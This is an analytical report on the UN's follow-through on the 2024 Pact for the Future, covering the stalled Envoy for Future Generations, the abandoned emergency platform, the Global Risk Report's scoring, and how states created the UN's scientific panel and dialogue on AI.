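The School of International Futures, which had campaigned for the Declaration, tried to remove the financial objection to appointing an Envoy. On the Declaration's first anniversary it published an open letter, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, which called for Guterres to appoint an Envoy that year, paid for by philanthropists. The School says in a separate article that this money exists, but does not name a donor or an amount. More than 70 organisations and 150 individuals signed the letter, including the Welsh commissioner and Thomas Hale. The Simon Institute, which had moved on to AI, is not among the organisations listed.

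According to the letter, the terms of reference gave the Envoy three tasks:

- help governments apply the Declaration;
- connect it with negotiations on other global issues;
- get the UN's own agencies to use it.

The signatories accepted that it was a bad time for new appointments but argued for an exception, because the UN was about to be reshaped and nobody had the job of asking how the changes would look in 30 years.

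Day makes this argument in more detail. He thinks UN80 lacked a purpose beyond saving money, and that an Envoy could have given it one by asking what kind of organisation would best handle the largest risks to humanity. States also had no agreed way of deciding which of their thousands of old instructions to the UN to drop. An Envoy could have offered principles for choosing and studies of how each cut would affect later generations. Day gives the example of disaster response, where cuts save money now but the long-term cost of disasters already runs into trillions of dollars. He also hoped that an Envoy would speak for small countries and young people, who had little say in UN80.

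This is a good argument for thinking about the future before making cuts, but a weaker one for an Envoy, because Day accepts that the Envoy could not have forced states to be more ambitious or directly influenced the budget process. The Envoy could have given useful advice to the states arguing about which programmes to close, but those states had declined to fund the post.

There are several arguments against an Envoy funded by foundations. The UN is cutting nearly a fifth of its posts, and staff who are losing their jobs will not care much who pays for a new office. An Envoy who depends on foundations also has to keep them interested, and governments may reasonably ask whose priorities the Envoy is promoting. The office would have had a weak mandate, since states only took note of it, and no authority over anyone.

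Wales has a stronger arrangement than a UN Envoy would have started with. A 2015 law requires public bodies to promote sustainable development, and a commissioner advises them and oversees how they do it. In the UN University's podcast, the commissioner, Derek Walker, discusses why the results have been mixed after eleven years and warns that many similar institutions elsewhere are under threat.

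If the donors were real, I'd expect the post to have been worth trying for a few years.

Appointing an Envoy would have cost member states little, and a well-chosen one might have advanced the less prominent work on the Declaration, much of which has fallen behind schedule.

### Focal points and friends

The tracker also covers the Declaration's instructions to the UN itself. The statuses below date from the winter of 2025–26 and come from the entry on the Envoy and the United Nations' *Paragraph 30* and *Paragraph 31*.

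| Task | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Write the Envoy's terms of reference and budget | July 2025 | Completed |
| Map the UN's existing skills and set a goal for 2028 | December 2025 | In progress |
| Design a training plan for UN staff and start it | March 2026 | In progress |
| Start helping governments that ask for it | March 2026 | Not started |
| Set up a network of focal points and write guidance | June 2026 | In progress |

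Focal points are staff members in each UN agency who take on a subject alongside their other work. Guterres's office planned their first meeting for the first three months of 2026, but it is unclear whether it took place. In August, Tilbury, one of the agenda's closest followers, still called the network "incoming" and mentioned no meeting or finished guidance. If the focal points did meet, they seem to have produced nothing she thought worth reporting.

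The UN Futures Lab, a more established network, trains UN staff in foresight, which means working through several possible futures before making a plan. Tilbury considers it the natural home for much of the work on the Declaration, but it predates the Declaration, so its training is not a result of the text. Guterres told states in March 2025 that the UN had also set up a Strategic Foresight Network.

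Jamaica and the Netherlands, the Declaration's former co-facilitators, have kept some governments involved through a Group of Friends, an informal club of states that support a cause. In October 2024, the British mission and the Stimson Center (2024) held two roundtables on next steps, including how states could champion the text, one with 26 senior representatives of member states and one with 29 people from the UN and civil society.

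The friends' clearest success is probably a phrase in the resolution on how states create and review the UN's mandates, which the Assembly adopted on 31 March 2026. Jamaica and New Zealand co-chaired the working group that produced it, and *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review* (Dodds, 2026) reproduces the text. The resolution's first principle is that mandates should have the greatest possible impact for states and the people the UN serves, "while taking into account the needs and interests of future generations". A diplomat can now quote this whenever states create or close a programme, but the principle doesn't specify how to take those interests into account, and it did not release the Envoy.

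### The July stocktaking and the 2028 review

On 14 July 2026, Assembly President Annalena Baerbock convened an informal meeting on progress with the Pact. She urged states to safeguard the needs of future generations, and a group of states described what they had done at home. IISD (2026) lists the achievements that Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed singled out. They include at least $700 billion in extra lending capacity at development banks and a new forum for borrowing countries, but nothing specifically about future generations.

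The School of International Futures held its own event in New York the same day. Its summary, *From Declaration to Delivery* (2026), concludes that the next phase is no longer about proving that governments can carry out the Declaration. It also finds that success depended on working through existing institutions instead of creating parallel ones, which is sensible but fits poorly with the campaign for an Envoy. Some participants later suggested a Security Council resolution on future generations. Russia could veto one, and it has kept its distance from the Declaration, although it sent someone to the event.

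The 2028 review is the only scheduled event that states cannot easily ignore. They will also review the whole Pact, with its 56 actions, at the start of that year's session. This should bring more heads of government to New York, but the topic of future generations will have to compete with debt, development and peacekeeping for their attention.

The Secretary-General's report for the review will also need something to measure, because governments can choose their own examples and leave out what they haven't done. The School has been surveying people who work on the subject for an independent stocktake before the review. The stocktake could help, especially if it includes the failures.

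### The European strategy

On 4 March 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness. Tilbury draws a sharp contrast with the UN, because within 18 months the EU had turned a declaration into a strategy with a responsible commissioner, Glenn Micallef, and a promise to report on progress.

The strategy has three parts. In the first, on policymaking, the Commission promises to use foresight and impact assessments, and to add its "Youth Check", which screens major proposals for their effects on young people, to its formal rules for preparing legislation. The second, on opportunities, covers education, jobs, housing and health, and lists inheritance tax as one influence on how wealth passes between generations. The third, on places, covers areas such as declining regions where young people have worse prospects. The Commission also plans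 to finish an index that tracks fairness between generations over time.

The commissioner's post does not depend on the Declaration. On 17 September 2024, five days before states adopted the text, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, proposed Micallef for a portfolio with intergenerational fairness in its title. The Youth Check already existed too. Housing, jobs and regional decline are ordinary European concerns, and a Commission worried about young voters would have had plenty of reason to address them without the Declaration.

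The clearest link between the Declaration and the European Commission's strategy is the date of the progress report, which the Commission set for early 2028 to match the UN review. The Commission also presents the whole strategy as its contribution to the Pact. Without the Declaration, it would probably have written a similar strategy with less mention of the UN and a different reporting date. A detailed European report may also influence the UN review by giving the 2028 meeting something concrete to discuss.

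The strategy is also mostly about people who are already alive. A 20-year-old who can't afford a flat does not belong to a future generation under the UN's definition. The parts on foresight and impact assessment could protect people born in 2100, but only if officials look that far ahead, which the Youth Check does not require. Tilbury's description includes little about the risks that concern longtermists most.

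### Has it changed anything in individual countries?

The School of International Futures claims that the Declaration "catalysed action in more than 100 countries" in its first year. It does not explain how it counted these countries, and many of its examples could have happened without the Declaration.

The Netherlands, for instance, has a Generation Test, in which officials examine how a policy would affect different generations. The School praises the Dutch for applying this kind of scrutiny to specific problems such as student loans. But the Dutch also co-led the negotiations on the Declaration, and their interest in future generations probably helps explain both that role and the scrutiny.

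Nigeria is a more promising case. In Rivers State, the Rivers 2050 initiative brought together thousands of citizens, young people and experts to agree on a long-term vision, and participants have called for legislation to support it. The School presents this as an example of the Declaration inspiring action where government is fragile. If that is right, the Declaration gave local campaigners some useful backing, which is roughly what a non-binding text can be expected to do. But the evidence comes from an organisation that promotes the Declaration, and the vision has not yet become law.

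### Who will be Secretary-General?

As of early December 2026, nobody knows who the next secretary-general will be. To recommend a candidate to the General Assembly, the Security Council needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto. It held its tenth straw poll on 30 November without agreeing on a candidate, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026).

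Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, who runs the UN's trade and development body, led with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of those four were from permanent members. Lana Nusseibeh, a diplomat from the United Arab Emirates, had eight in favour and five against, with only one permanent member opposed. According to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026), the American ambassador has raised the possibility of "contingency plans", and some diplomats think an under-secretary-general could act as caretaker from January.

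In July, participants at the School's event suggested asking the candidates whether they agreed with Guterres that the Secretary-General is a steward for future generations as well as the present one. None of the leading candidates seems to have answered publicly. A caretaker would be unlikely to create a senior post that Guterres had left on hold for more than a year. A permanent successor could appoint an Envoy using the existing terms of reference, and will in any case have to produce the report for 2028.

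## Can the UN now respond better to a global catastrophe?

*Our Common Agenda* proposed an emergency platform and a regular report on global risk, both for catastrophes of any kind. Less than a month before states adopted the Pact, they removed the platform from it. The UN has published one edition of the report, which is mostly an opinion survey. If a pandemic struck next year, the UN would probably respond a little better than it did in 2020, but mainly because of what governments have since agreed at the World Health Organization.

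### How the emergency platform would have worked

In March 2023 Guterres set out a detailed design in the United Nations' *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks* (2023), a policy brief for the Summit. The platform would be a set of protocols, with no permanent staff, for responding to "complex global shocks", events that severely disrupt life for a large share of the world's people and spread from one sector to others. His examples were COVID-19 and the 2022 cost-of-living crisis. His list of possible future shocks includes pandemics, accidents or attacks with biological agents, failures of the internet and major events in space. It doesn't name nuclear war or AI, though a final entry for unforeseen risks could cover almost anything.

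A platform would go through six steps:

1. The Secretary-General consults the president of the General Assembly, the president of the Security Council where appropriate, the relevant governments or regional bodies, and the agencies that deal with that kind of crisis.
2. He decides whether to convene a platform. He considers how severe the crisis is, how far it reaches, how many sectors it affects and whether existing arrangements can cope. There is no numerical threshold and no vote.
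3. Agencies lend him staff from a list prepared in advance.
4. He brings together willing governments, international lenders, companies, scientists and civil society groups, and asks them for specific commitments, such as money or a change of policy.
5. He reports regularly to the General Assembly.
6. The platform closes after a fixed period, unless he extends it.

In 2021 Guterres wrote that a big enough crisis would trigger the platform "automatically". By 2023 this meant that he would decide whether to trigger it, without having to ask states for permission each time. He wanted the General Assembly to give him a "standing authority" to do so.

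The Secretary-General could already do much of this without the platform. In April 2022 he set up a Global Crisis Response Group on food, energy and finance, invited six heads of state and government to champion it and had his deputy chair its steering committee. The General Assembly welcomed the group the following month. The platform would mainly have made such improvised responses routine, with staff who knew beforehand that they might be needed.

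### What did states object to?

*Complex Global Shocks, Emergency Platforms, and United Nations Reform* (Hoffman, 2024) reviews the debate shortly before the Summit. Most states liked the idea of an emergency platform but had questions. Some governments in the Global South insisted that a platform must not interfere in countries' internal affairs. Other critics thought it would duplicate the work of agencies that already coordinate relief, or that it was unnecessary because the Secretary-General already had the authority he needed. There were also demands for a clear exit, so that no emergency could become permanent.

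Guterres had avoided numerical triggers for the platform because he thought they could mislead, but some critics wanted them, to stop anyone from declaring an emergency for political reasons. Hoffman expected some developing countries to argue that a crisis would count as a "complex global shock" only if it hurt rich countries too. The platform came with no new money, so sceptics could dismiss it as public relations.

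The worry about sovereignty seems exaggerated. Guterres had promised to respect it fully, and nobody would have had to make a commitment. But a Secretary-General who can declare a global emergency has some power over what governments must discuss, which a government hiding an outbreak would have good reason to dislike. The complaint about duplication is more convincing, because Guterres had already convened the 2022 group without a platform.

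The co-facilitators weakened the proposal in stages:

- **January 2024:** States would "encourage" the Secretary-General to write protocols and convene an "Emergency Platform" when a shock occurred.
- **May:** They would "request" him to convene "emergency platforms". The plural and the lower case made it clear that these would not be an institution.
- **July:** They would ask him only to develop the protocols, in consultation with states. The principles now included "national ownership and consent".
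- **August:** He would present protocols "for the consideration of Member States". The draft also specified that an armed conflict is not by itself a complex global shock.
- **September:** The adopted text asks him to "consider approaches" to strengthening the UN's response, "within existing authorities".

This last version is Action 54 of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), which does not mention emergency platforms. States kept the definition of a complex global shock and a promise to uphold the Secretary-General's role in convening states in a crisis. Hoffman had predicted they would agree to some kind of coordination mechanism, a reasonable guess from the August draft. The drafts do not show who insisted on deleting the emergency platforms.

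Guterres has presented little in public since then. According to *Action 54(a)*, a page of the UN's tracker for the Pact, his office set up an internal task team and wrote a short paper that maps existing arrangements, defines terms and plans how to consult states. The consultation was due in the last three months of 2025. He also promised to finish standard operating procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025. It is unclear whether he did, or what states told him. Good procedures would help UN staff know whom to call in the first week of a crisis, but they would not require any government or company to respond.

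### An engineered pandemic, in 2020 and now

Suppose that in March 2027 hospitals on three continents report a new virus, and geneticists conclude that somebody designed it.

The World Health Organization would lead the medical response, as it did in 2020, but with better rules. Governments have amended the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report and respond to outbreaks, and have adopted a Pandemic Agreement. But in late July 2026 they were still negotiating the agreement's annex on sharing pathogen samples and the benefits that come from them, according to a draft declaration from the United Nations (2026). The annex would matter a great deal once countries started competing for vaccines. In the same draft, which diplomats prepared for a leaders' meeting in September, states describe the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

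The platform was meant for everything outside medicine, such as closed ports, food shortages and governments running out of money. Guterres's brief describes the response to COVID-19 as poorly coordinated. International schemes to supply vaccines started quickly, but distribution became political and very uneven, and many developing countries could not get enough finance.

Under the 2023 design, the Secretary-General could make his calls, announce a platform and have a team of borrowed specialists working almost immediately. He would then ask lenders, shipping companies, vaccine makers and willing governments to make public commitments. Under Action 54 he can still invite all of them, as he did in 2022. But he would have to find staff and negotiate with each agency while the virus spread, unless the internal procedures already cover this.

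A two-week delay would hardly matter in a slow crisis over food prices. But if cases of a disease double every three days, they multiply about 25-fold in two weeks, so an early start could save many lives if it led governments to act sooner, which is very uncertain. COVID-19 vaccines reached poor countries late largely because richer countries had bought so many of the early doses, and a platform could only have asked them to share.

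Someone would also have to find out who made the designed virus and whether they had another. The platform was never meant to investigate this. In the Pact, states promise to ensure that anyone who uses biological weapons is "identified and held accountable", but they create no new way to identify them. The bioweapons treaty's small support unit could not investigate either. If a government suspected that the virus came from one of its own laboratories, it could cite the principle of "national ownership and consent", which is still in Action 54, to limit the UN's involvement.

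### What is in the global risk report?

The United Nations (2024) told respondents in its survey questionnaire that the *Global Risk Report* would appear before the Summit. The report's cover is dated 2024, but the UN did not release it until July 2025.

The UN team and its partners drew over 100 risks from more than 40 existing risk reports. Researchers at the University of Denver assessed each one, UN specialists reviewed the shortlist, and a committee of Guterres's senior officials approved a final list of 28. Between February and May 2024, the UN ran an online survey of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups. It received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, removing most of the others because they had answered too few questions. Nearly half of the remaining responses came from Europe and North America, and 83 were official responses from member states.

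Respondents rated how likely each risk was to harm a large portion of humanity by 2050 and how severe the effects would be, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The team combined the two ratings into an importance score, apparently by multiplying them, which would make the maximum 49. Respondents also used the 1 to 7 scale to rate how well multilateral institutions could identify, reduce and mitigate risks. The readiness score below is the average of these ratings.

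| Risk | Rank out of 28 | Importance | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 1 | 37.2 | 4.8 |
| Large-scale war | 10 | 32.6 | 4.3 |
| Biorisks (disease outbreaks of any origin) | 11 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| New pandemic | 12 | 32.1 | 4.2 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 16 | 31.1 | 4.2 |
| AI and frontier technologies | 17 | 31.0 | 4.1 |
| Space-based event | 28 | 23.4 | 3.6 |

The ranks exaggerate some small differences. Only 1.3 points separate biorisks in 11th place from AI in 17th. Forty-two percent of respondents expected serious harm from AI to begin between 2025 and 2031, the highest share for any risk, followed by a new pandemic at 41%. But the survey defined AI risk mainly through examples such as inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation, so it is hard to know how many respondents were thinking of a loss of human control. The answers also date from the first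 half of 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then.

The scoring method is a bigger problem for anyone interested in catastrophes. Suppose one disaster is certain to kill 5 million people, and another has a one in ten chance of killing 5 billion. The second has 100 times as many expected deaths. But a respondent might reasonably give the first a 7 for likelihood and a 6 for severity, and the second a 2 and a 7. Multiplying the scores gives 42 for the smaller disaster and 14 for the larger one. A seven-point scale can't reflect how much worse the end of civilisation would be than a very bad decade, so this survey can't show whether the UN should worry more about pollution or engineered viruses.

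Guterres warns in the preface that "we remain dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". His respondents were less pessimistic, giving readiness an average score of 4.3 across all the risks, slightly above the middle of the scale. They thought institutions were better at identifying risks (4.7) than at reducing or mitigating them (4.1 for each). Each person rated readiness for only five randomly chosen risks, so at most about 200 people rated each risk, and a gap of 0.1 between two risks means very little.

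Such gaps still affected the report's main result, a list of 11 "Global Vulnerabilities" that are both important and poorly prepared for. The list includes AI, biorisks and a new pandemic, but not large-scale war, which scored higher than biorisks on importance and, after rounding, the same on readiness. The team also left out weapons of mass destruction, including nuclear weapons, although that category differed from AI by only a tenth of a point on each measure.

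The report ends with four scenarios for the years to 2050, from a collapse of cooperation to a great success. In the pandemic scenario, one of the hopeful ones, countries share vaccines and limit the damage. Working through a pandemic in which countries don't share vaccines would have been more useful.

### The gap report

The United Nations University has proposed something different, a "gap report" on global catastrophic risk. The obvious model is the UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report*, which every year compares the emissions countries are heading for with the level needed to meet their climate goals. It shows how far behind governments are and whether they are catching up. The survey, by contrast, shows how worried people are, which could change with the news even if governments did nothing.

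Such a report would be harder to write about catastrophes. Governments have agreed on temperature goals and can count emissions in tonnes, but they have never agreed on how much risk of an engineered pandemic is acceptable, and nobody can measure that risk well.

A modest version could track whether governments have delivered the protections they promised. For example, 81 of the bioweapons treaty's 189 members had not submitted their yearly reports by September 2025. Similar figures for laboratory inspections, vaccine capacity or contacts between nuclear powers would not measure the chance of extinction, but they could embarrass ministers, and governments could improve them by the following year. The *Global Risk Report* has no comparable figures for what each government has done.

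### What does the Pact commit states to?

The Pact's second paragraph uses the words "catastrophic" and "existential", which never appeared in the Declaration. The zero draft described "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". In the adopted text, states are "confronted by rising catastrophic and existential risks, many caused by the choices we make". This is one of the few passages on the subject that became stronger during the negotiations, but the paragraph does not define either term or give anyone a task.

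The actions on weapons are more specific. On nuclear weapons, states:

- recommit to eliminating them completely, without setting a date;
- call removing the danger of nuclear war the immediate goal;
- promise to honour existing assurances about not using or threatening to use nuclear weapons;
- promise to take "all possible steps" to prevent nuclear war;
- will try to speed up their "respective" disarmament obligations, which leaves each state with only the obligations it already has.

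States promise better ways of anticipating and preparing for biological risks, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. They also promise to develop measures to strengthen the ban on biological weapons, "including possible legally binding measures". The bioweapons treaty's members had already given their working group a similar job in 2022. States are even more cautious about a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament, recommending that the Assembly "pursue work that could support preparation of" one.

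The Club of Rome, the think tank behind *The Limits to Growth*, has criticised the Pact's commitments as superficial. This is hard to dispute for nuclear weapons, since the Pact requires no state to dismantle a warhead, change its plans for using one or report on either. The criticism is a little harsh for biological weapons, because the Pact supports an ongoing negotiation that might produce something binding.

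The usual defence of agreed language is that it is a first step, and there is some support for that here. Guterres cited Action 54 when he promised the new procedures, so even the phrase "consider approaches" gave his staff a reason to spend time on the problem. Diplomats can also quote the line on existential risk if someone says the subject is too exotic for the UN.

But agreed language can also make a lost point harder to reopen. Anyone who now proposes a platform with standing authority will have to explain why states should go beyond "existing authorities", a limit they all accepted in 2024. The zero draft did not contain that phrase, so on this point supporters of the platform may have been better off before the Pact.

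### Capacity

| | Response to global shocks | Global risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | To "consider approaches" | The Secretary-General's own initiative |
| Staff and money | An internal task team | UN staff and university partners |
| Information | Whatever agencies and governments share | Mostly survey opinions |
| Authority to make others act | None | None |
| Dated review | The review of the whole Pact in September 2028 | A second edition, promised by December 2026 |

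The full 2023 design would have passed more of the test, but not all of it. It included a standing mandate and a list of staff who could start immediately, and states gave up both when they deleted the platform. It included no new money, since Guterres planned to pay the initial costs from existing resources, and it gave nobody the power to compel a government. Guterres wanted UN agencies and international lenders to report to him during a crisis. That would have given him better information, but they would still have answered to their own governing bodies.

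The risk report can be useful without authority over anyone, but only if new editions keep appearing. Guterres promised the second edition for the month he leaves office. His successor could drop the series or make it more like a gap report.

The successor could also revive regular exercises to test the system for weak points, which were part of the 2021 proposal but which Guterres left out of the 2023 brief. An exercise among UN agencies would surely fall within existing authorities, and it would cost much less than finding the same problems during a pandemic. Getting governments to take part may be harder, as the Simon Institute found with its own pandemic exercise.

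## How did the UN come to have a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI?

The states that removed the emergency platform from the Pact in September 2024 agreed, in the same package, to create two UN bodies for AI, a scientific panel and a dialogue. They had less to fear from these, because a panel writes reports, a dialogue holds meetings, and neither can tell a government what to do. Several groups suggested a panel at around the same time, including UN advisers, AI company founders and safety researchers. The Simon Institute trained diplomats for the negotiations, but it had not asked for a panel in its own submission to the Compact, and states chose a design quite unlike the one the institute's founders had helped to propose.

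### Where the idea came from

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), an article from AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, traces the panel and the dialogue to the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which Guterres published in 2020. But the roadmap proposed something looser, an advisory body on AI that would include governments, companies and academics. Guterres proposed the Compact a year later in *Our Common Agenda*, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. He did not convene his High-level Advisory Body on AI until 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject urgent.

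According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, the advisory body's final report in 2024 proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. That report came out in the same month as the Compact, too late to have shaped it much. The body's interim report could have influenced it more. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, noted that the interim report had made a similar recommendation and that drafts of the Compact already included a panel. Members of the advisory body wrote in The Asset that they were pleased that states had taken up several of their proposals. Their premise was that countries need a common understanding of AI before they can govern it.

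The obvious model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Others had already suggested copying it. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked 41 people from 25 organisations what the Compact should contain on AI. Its *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Governance for the Global Digital Compact* (2023) lists DeepMind, the OECD and the Legal Priorities Project among the organisations, and Seifert took part for the Simon Institute. The participants submitted 224 ideas, including one for the UN to create a body like the IPCC to analyse the most important challenges in AI. Participants could contribute anonymously, so it is unclear who suggested this.

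Of the 34 people who answered a question about the Compact, 18 had not been aware of it. The respondents were specialists in AI governance, so the Simon Institute's claim that others were neglecting the UN had some merit.

In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, Eric Schmidt, Dario Amodei and others proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment. Suleyman and Amodei ran AI companies, and Schmidt had run Google. Their panel would have studied what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what dangers follow. This was a much narrower subject than the one the UN chose.

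In the adopted text of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, states recognise that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, "some of which are not yet fully known". The AI section commits them to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. It also covers compatible standards and help for developing countries that want to use AI. States asked the Assembly's president to appoint two co-facilitators to settle the difficult questions they had left open, such as who would sit on the Panel and who would pay for it.

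### What did the Simon Institute ask for?

*The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, the Simon Institute's 2023 submission, focuses on the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. It argues that developers grow these systems more than they design them. Adding computing power brings new capabilities, but nobody can predict which ones, and even the engineers don't know how a model reaches its conclusions. The institute thought that bias, misinformation and a possible loss of human control all had this common source, so people who worried about any one of them could support the same remedies.

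| The institute's demand | The adopted Compact |
|---|---|
| Reliable tools for interpreting AI models | Transparency in general |
| Experts balanced with assemblies of citizens | "Meaningful participation of all stakeholders" |
| Accountability for foundation models, including liability for harm | Accountability for AI systems in general |
| Development policy that takes account of AI's risks | A "risk-based approach" |
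| Scholarships for experts from poorer countries, and AI forecasters at the UN | Partnerships for AI training and access |
| An international forum to coordinate AI audits | A general dialogue, with no role in audits |
| Shared reports of AI incidents, and rights for whistleblowers | Neither |
| Compatible safety standards | A call for standards bodies to work together on them |

The clearest match is on standards, which was also the easiest demand to accept because international standards bodies were already working on AI. States left out audits and incident reports, which would have given governments new information about particular AI systems. The institute had called audits a "win-win" because companies were eager to prove they could be trusted. That was optimistic, since audits are less attractive to companies that might fail them.

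The submission did not ask for a scientific panel. At most, it suggested that the UN's proposed Futures Lab hire people to forecast AI's capabilities and harms. But the submission is a slightly unfair test of the institute's influence, because the institute had read the others filed by the end of January 2023 and wrote its own to complement them. It was looking for ideas the others had left out, and such ideas are often missing because few governments want to take them up.

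The institute tried again when the Compact's zero draft appeared in April 2024. A post on the EA Forum, *Release of UN’s draft related to the governance of AI*, summarises its seven-page response. The institute liked the draft's four new mechanisms and its precise commitments, but it wanted states to:

- distinguish advanced AI from narrow systems, so that they could be strict about safety with the first and generous about access to the second;
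- agree on red lines, meaning thresholds beyond which the risk would be unacceptable;
- recognise how much the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain;
- settle where and how countries would make decisions about AI.

States did not adopt red lines or treat advanced AI separately. They partly addressed the last point by creating the Dialogue, a forum for discussing AI that has no power to make decisions.

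### Training the negotiators

The institute probably had more contact with the negotiators through its courses than through its submissions. On 6 and 7 February 2024, it ran a seminar in New York with UNITAR and Costa Rica's mission to the UN, to prepare diplomats for the talks on the Compact and the Pact. More than 60 people from dozens of countries attended, according to UNITAR (2024).

Stauffer and his colleague Belinda Cleeland began with a technical introduction to AI, joined by Lewis Ho, a governance researcher at Google DeepMind. They then covered risks and opportunities and led exercises in which diplomats imagined how the UN might influence AI. A third session compared ways of governing different kinds of AI. An adviser from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy joined the last session.

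Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan Valverde, helped open the seminar. Nine months later, the Assembly's president chose her and Spain's ambassador, Héctor Gómez Hernández, to lead the negotiations on the Panel and the Dialogue. So the institute knew one of the two lead negotiators before she was appointed. UNITAR's account gives no evidence that the course changed what she or anyone else did.

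The institute had also held a workshop on frontier technologies with the UN Futures Lab network in September 2023. In 2025 it offered workshops to support the negotiations on the two AI bodies, according to its Digital Watch profile, and gave policymakers private, individual advice. It also published recommendations on the two bodies that year, so it was teaching diplomats about the options while arguing for some of them. Advocacy groups often do this, but it makes the institute's reputation for neutral facilitation harder to maintain.

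### Rival designs for the Panel

The 2024 paper by Pouget and colleagues, which came out of a workshop held by Carnegie and Oxford, is the fullest public statement of what the institute's founders wanted. Its 24 authors included Seifert, Stauffer, Cleeland and Estier, as well as Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who had run the Future of Life Institute's consultation. Not every author agreed with every point.

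The paper mainly argues that no single report can do everything. Many countries care more about gaining access to AI than about its dangers, so a UN report has to cover benefits as well as risks to win their support. But a broad report takes longer and gives governments more to argue about. Peer-reviewed research is reliable but often out of date in this field, and companies keep much of the newest data to themselves.

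Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, with governments closely involved, as at the IPCC. A separate body of independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, building on one that Britain had commissioned from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in 2023. Pouget and colleagues warned against a purely scientific process inside the UN, because it might dilute the material on risk and still fail to win governments' support.

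Spain and Costa Rica held their first consultation in January 2025. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) set out the possible functions and structure of both bodies at the end of February. A zero draft followed on 19 March, and states had gone through it five times by 12 May, according to the timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. Under the draft, the Assembly would elect 40 people to an advisory committee, and the Secretary-General would appoint 20 to an expert committee that would oversee the reports.

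*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) would have replaced the advisory committee with a council of 40 member states, to give governments some influence without letting any one of them stop a report. Scientists with no current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. The council would need a two-thirds majority to change the text itself.

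If all 40 states had voted, the council would have needed 27 votes to change a sentence. But it would also have needed the same majority to approve the final report, so 14 states could have blocked it. That is still much harder than blocking a text that requires consensus.

| | Pouget and colleagues | Zero draft | Morse and colleagues | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Scientists working with governments | 20 experts, with 40 advisers | 15 to 20 experts, with working groups | 40 experts |
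| Governments' role | Deep involvement in the report | Elect the advisers | Approve and amend the report | Appoint the experts |
| Main report | Every few years | Every year | Every year | Every year |

The proposal closest to the final structure came from AI Policy Lab (2025), a group at Umeå University in Sweden, which had suggested 35 to 50 experts led by a chair and vice-chairs.

By 2025 the institute seems to have wanted something different. Its declared aim was then a panel, supported by the United States and China, that could quickly build consensus on AI's capabilities and risks, which would be difficult on a cycle of several years. It got the speed and China's support, but not American support. The zero draft of the Panel's mandate also listed "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", as the copy in the business response from ICC (2025) shows, but the adopted text leaves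 out "capabilities". The omission may not matter much, because the Panel can hardly assess risks without discussing what AI can do, but a government that wants the Panel to avoid the subject can cite it.

### What states adopted

The Assembly adopted the terms for both bodies without a vote on 26 August 2025, as resolution 79/325. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel has 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, so they don't represent their governments or employers. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country.

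The Panel summarises and analyses existing research in one report a year, and can also write shorter briefs on particular subjects. It has no power to test AI systems or to demand data from the companies that build them. Its findings must be relevant to policy, but it cannot recommend policies. For example, it could report that a common safety test misses many dangerous behaviours, but not that governments should require a better one.

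The Panel presents its report at the Dialogue, which meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attend, and can discuss seven broad themes, including safety, human rights, open-source software and the gaps between rich and poor countries. Two days is not long for this, since a three-minute speech from each of the 193 member states would take nearly ten hours in total. The co-chairs of the first Dialogue, from El Salvador and Estonia, were keen to avoid a series of speeches, according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), a summary of a meeting with diplomats that February.

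The co-chairs of each Dialogue write their own summary, so states don't have to agree on a text. This makes the meeting easier to hold, but it also lets governments hear the Panel's findings without responding to them. The first real negotiation comes with the second Dialogue in 2027, whose co-chairs must consult states on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These understandings will inform a review of the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly may also decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue.

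### How did the UN choose the 40 members?

The UN invited applications between 25 September and 31 October 2025 and received more than 2,600, from over 140 countries. Several UN bodies, including the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), reviewed the candidates, according to UNRIC's *Belgian philosopher*, an interview with one of those chosen. Guterres then recommended 40 people for the Assembly to appoint as a single list. He had to balance expertise, region and gender, and could include no UN employees and no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same organisation. The list had 19 women and 21 men.

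The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. Bengio's election links the Panel to the separate report on advanced AI that he led. Pouget and colleagues had suggested such an overlap, though they wanted to keep the two efforts distinct.

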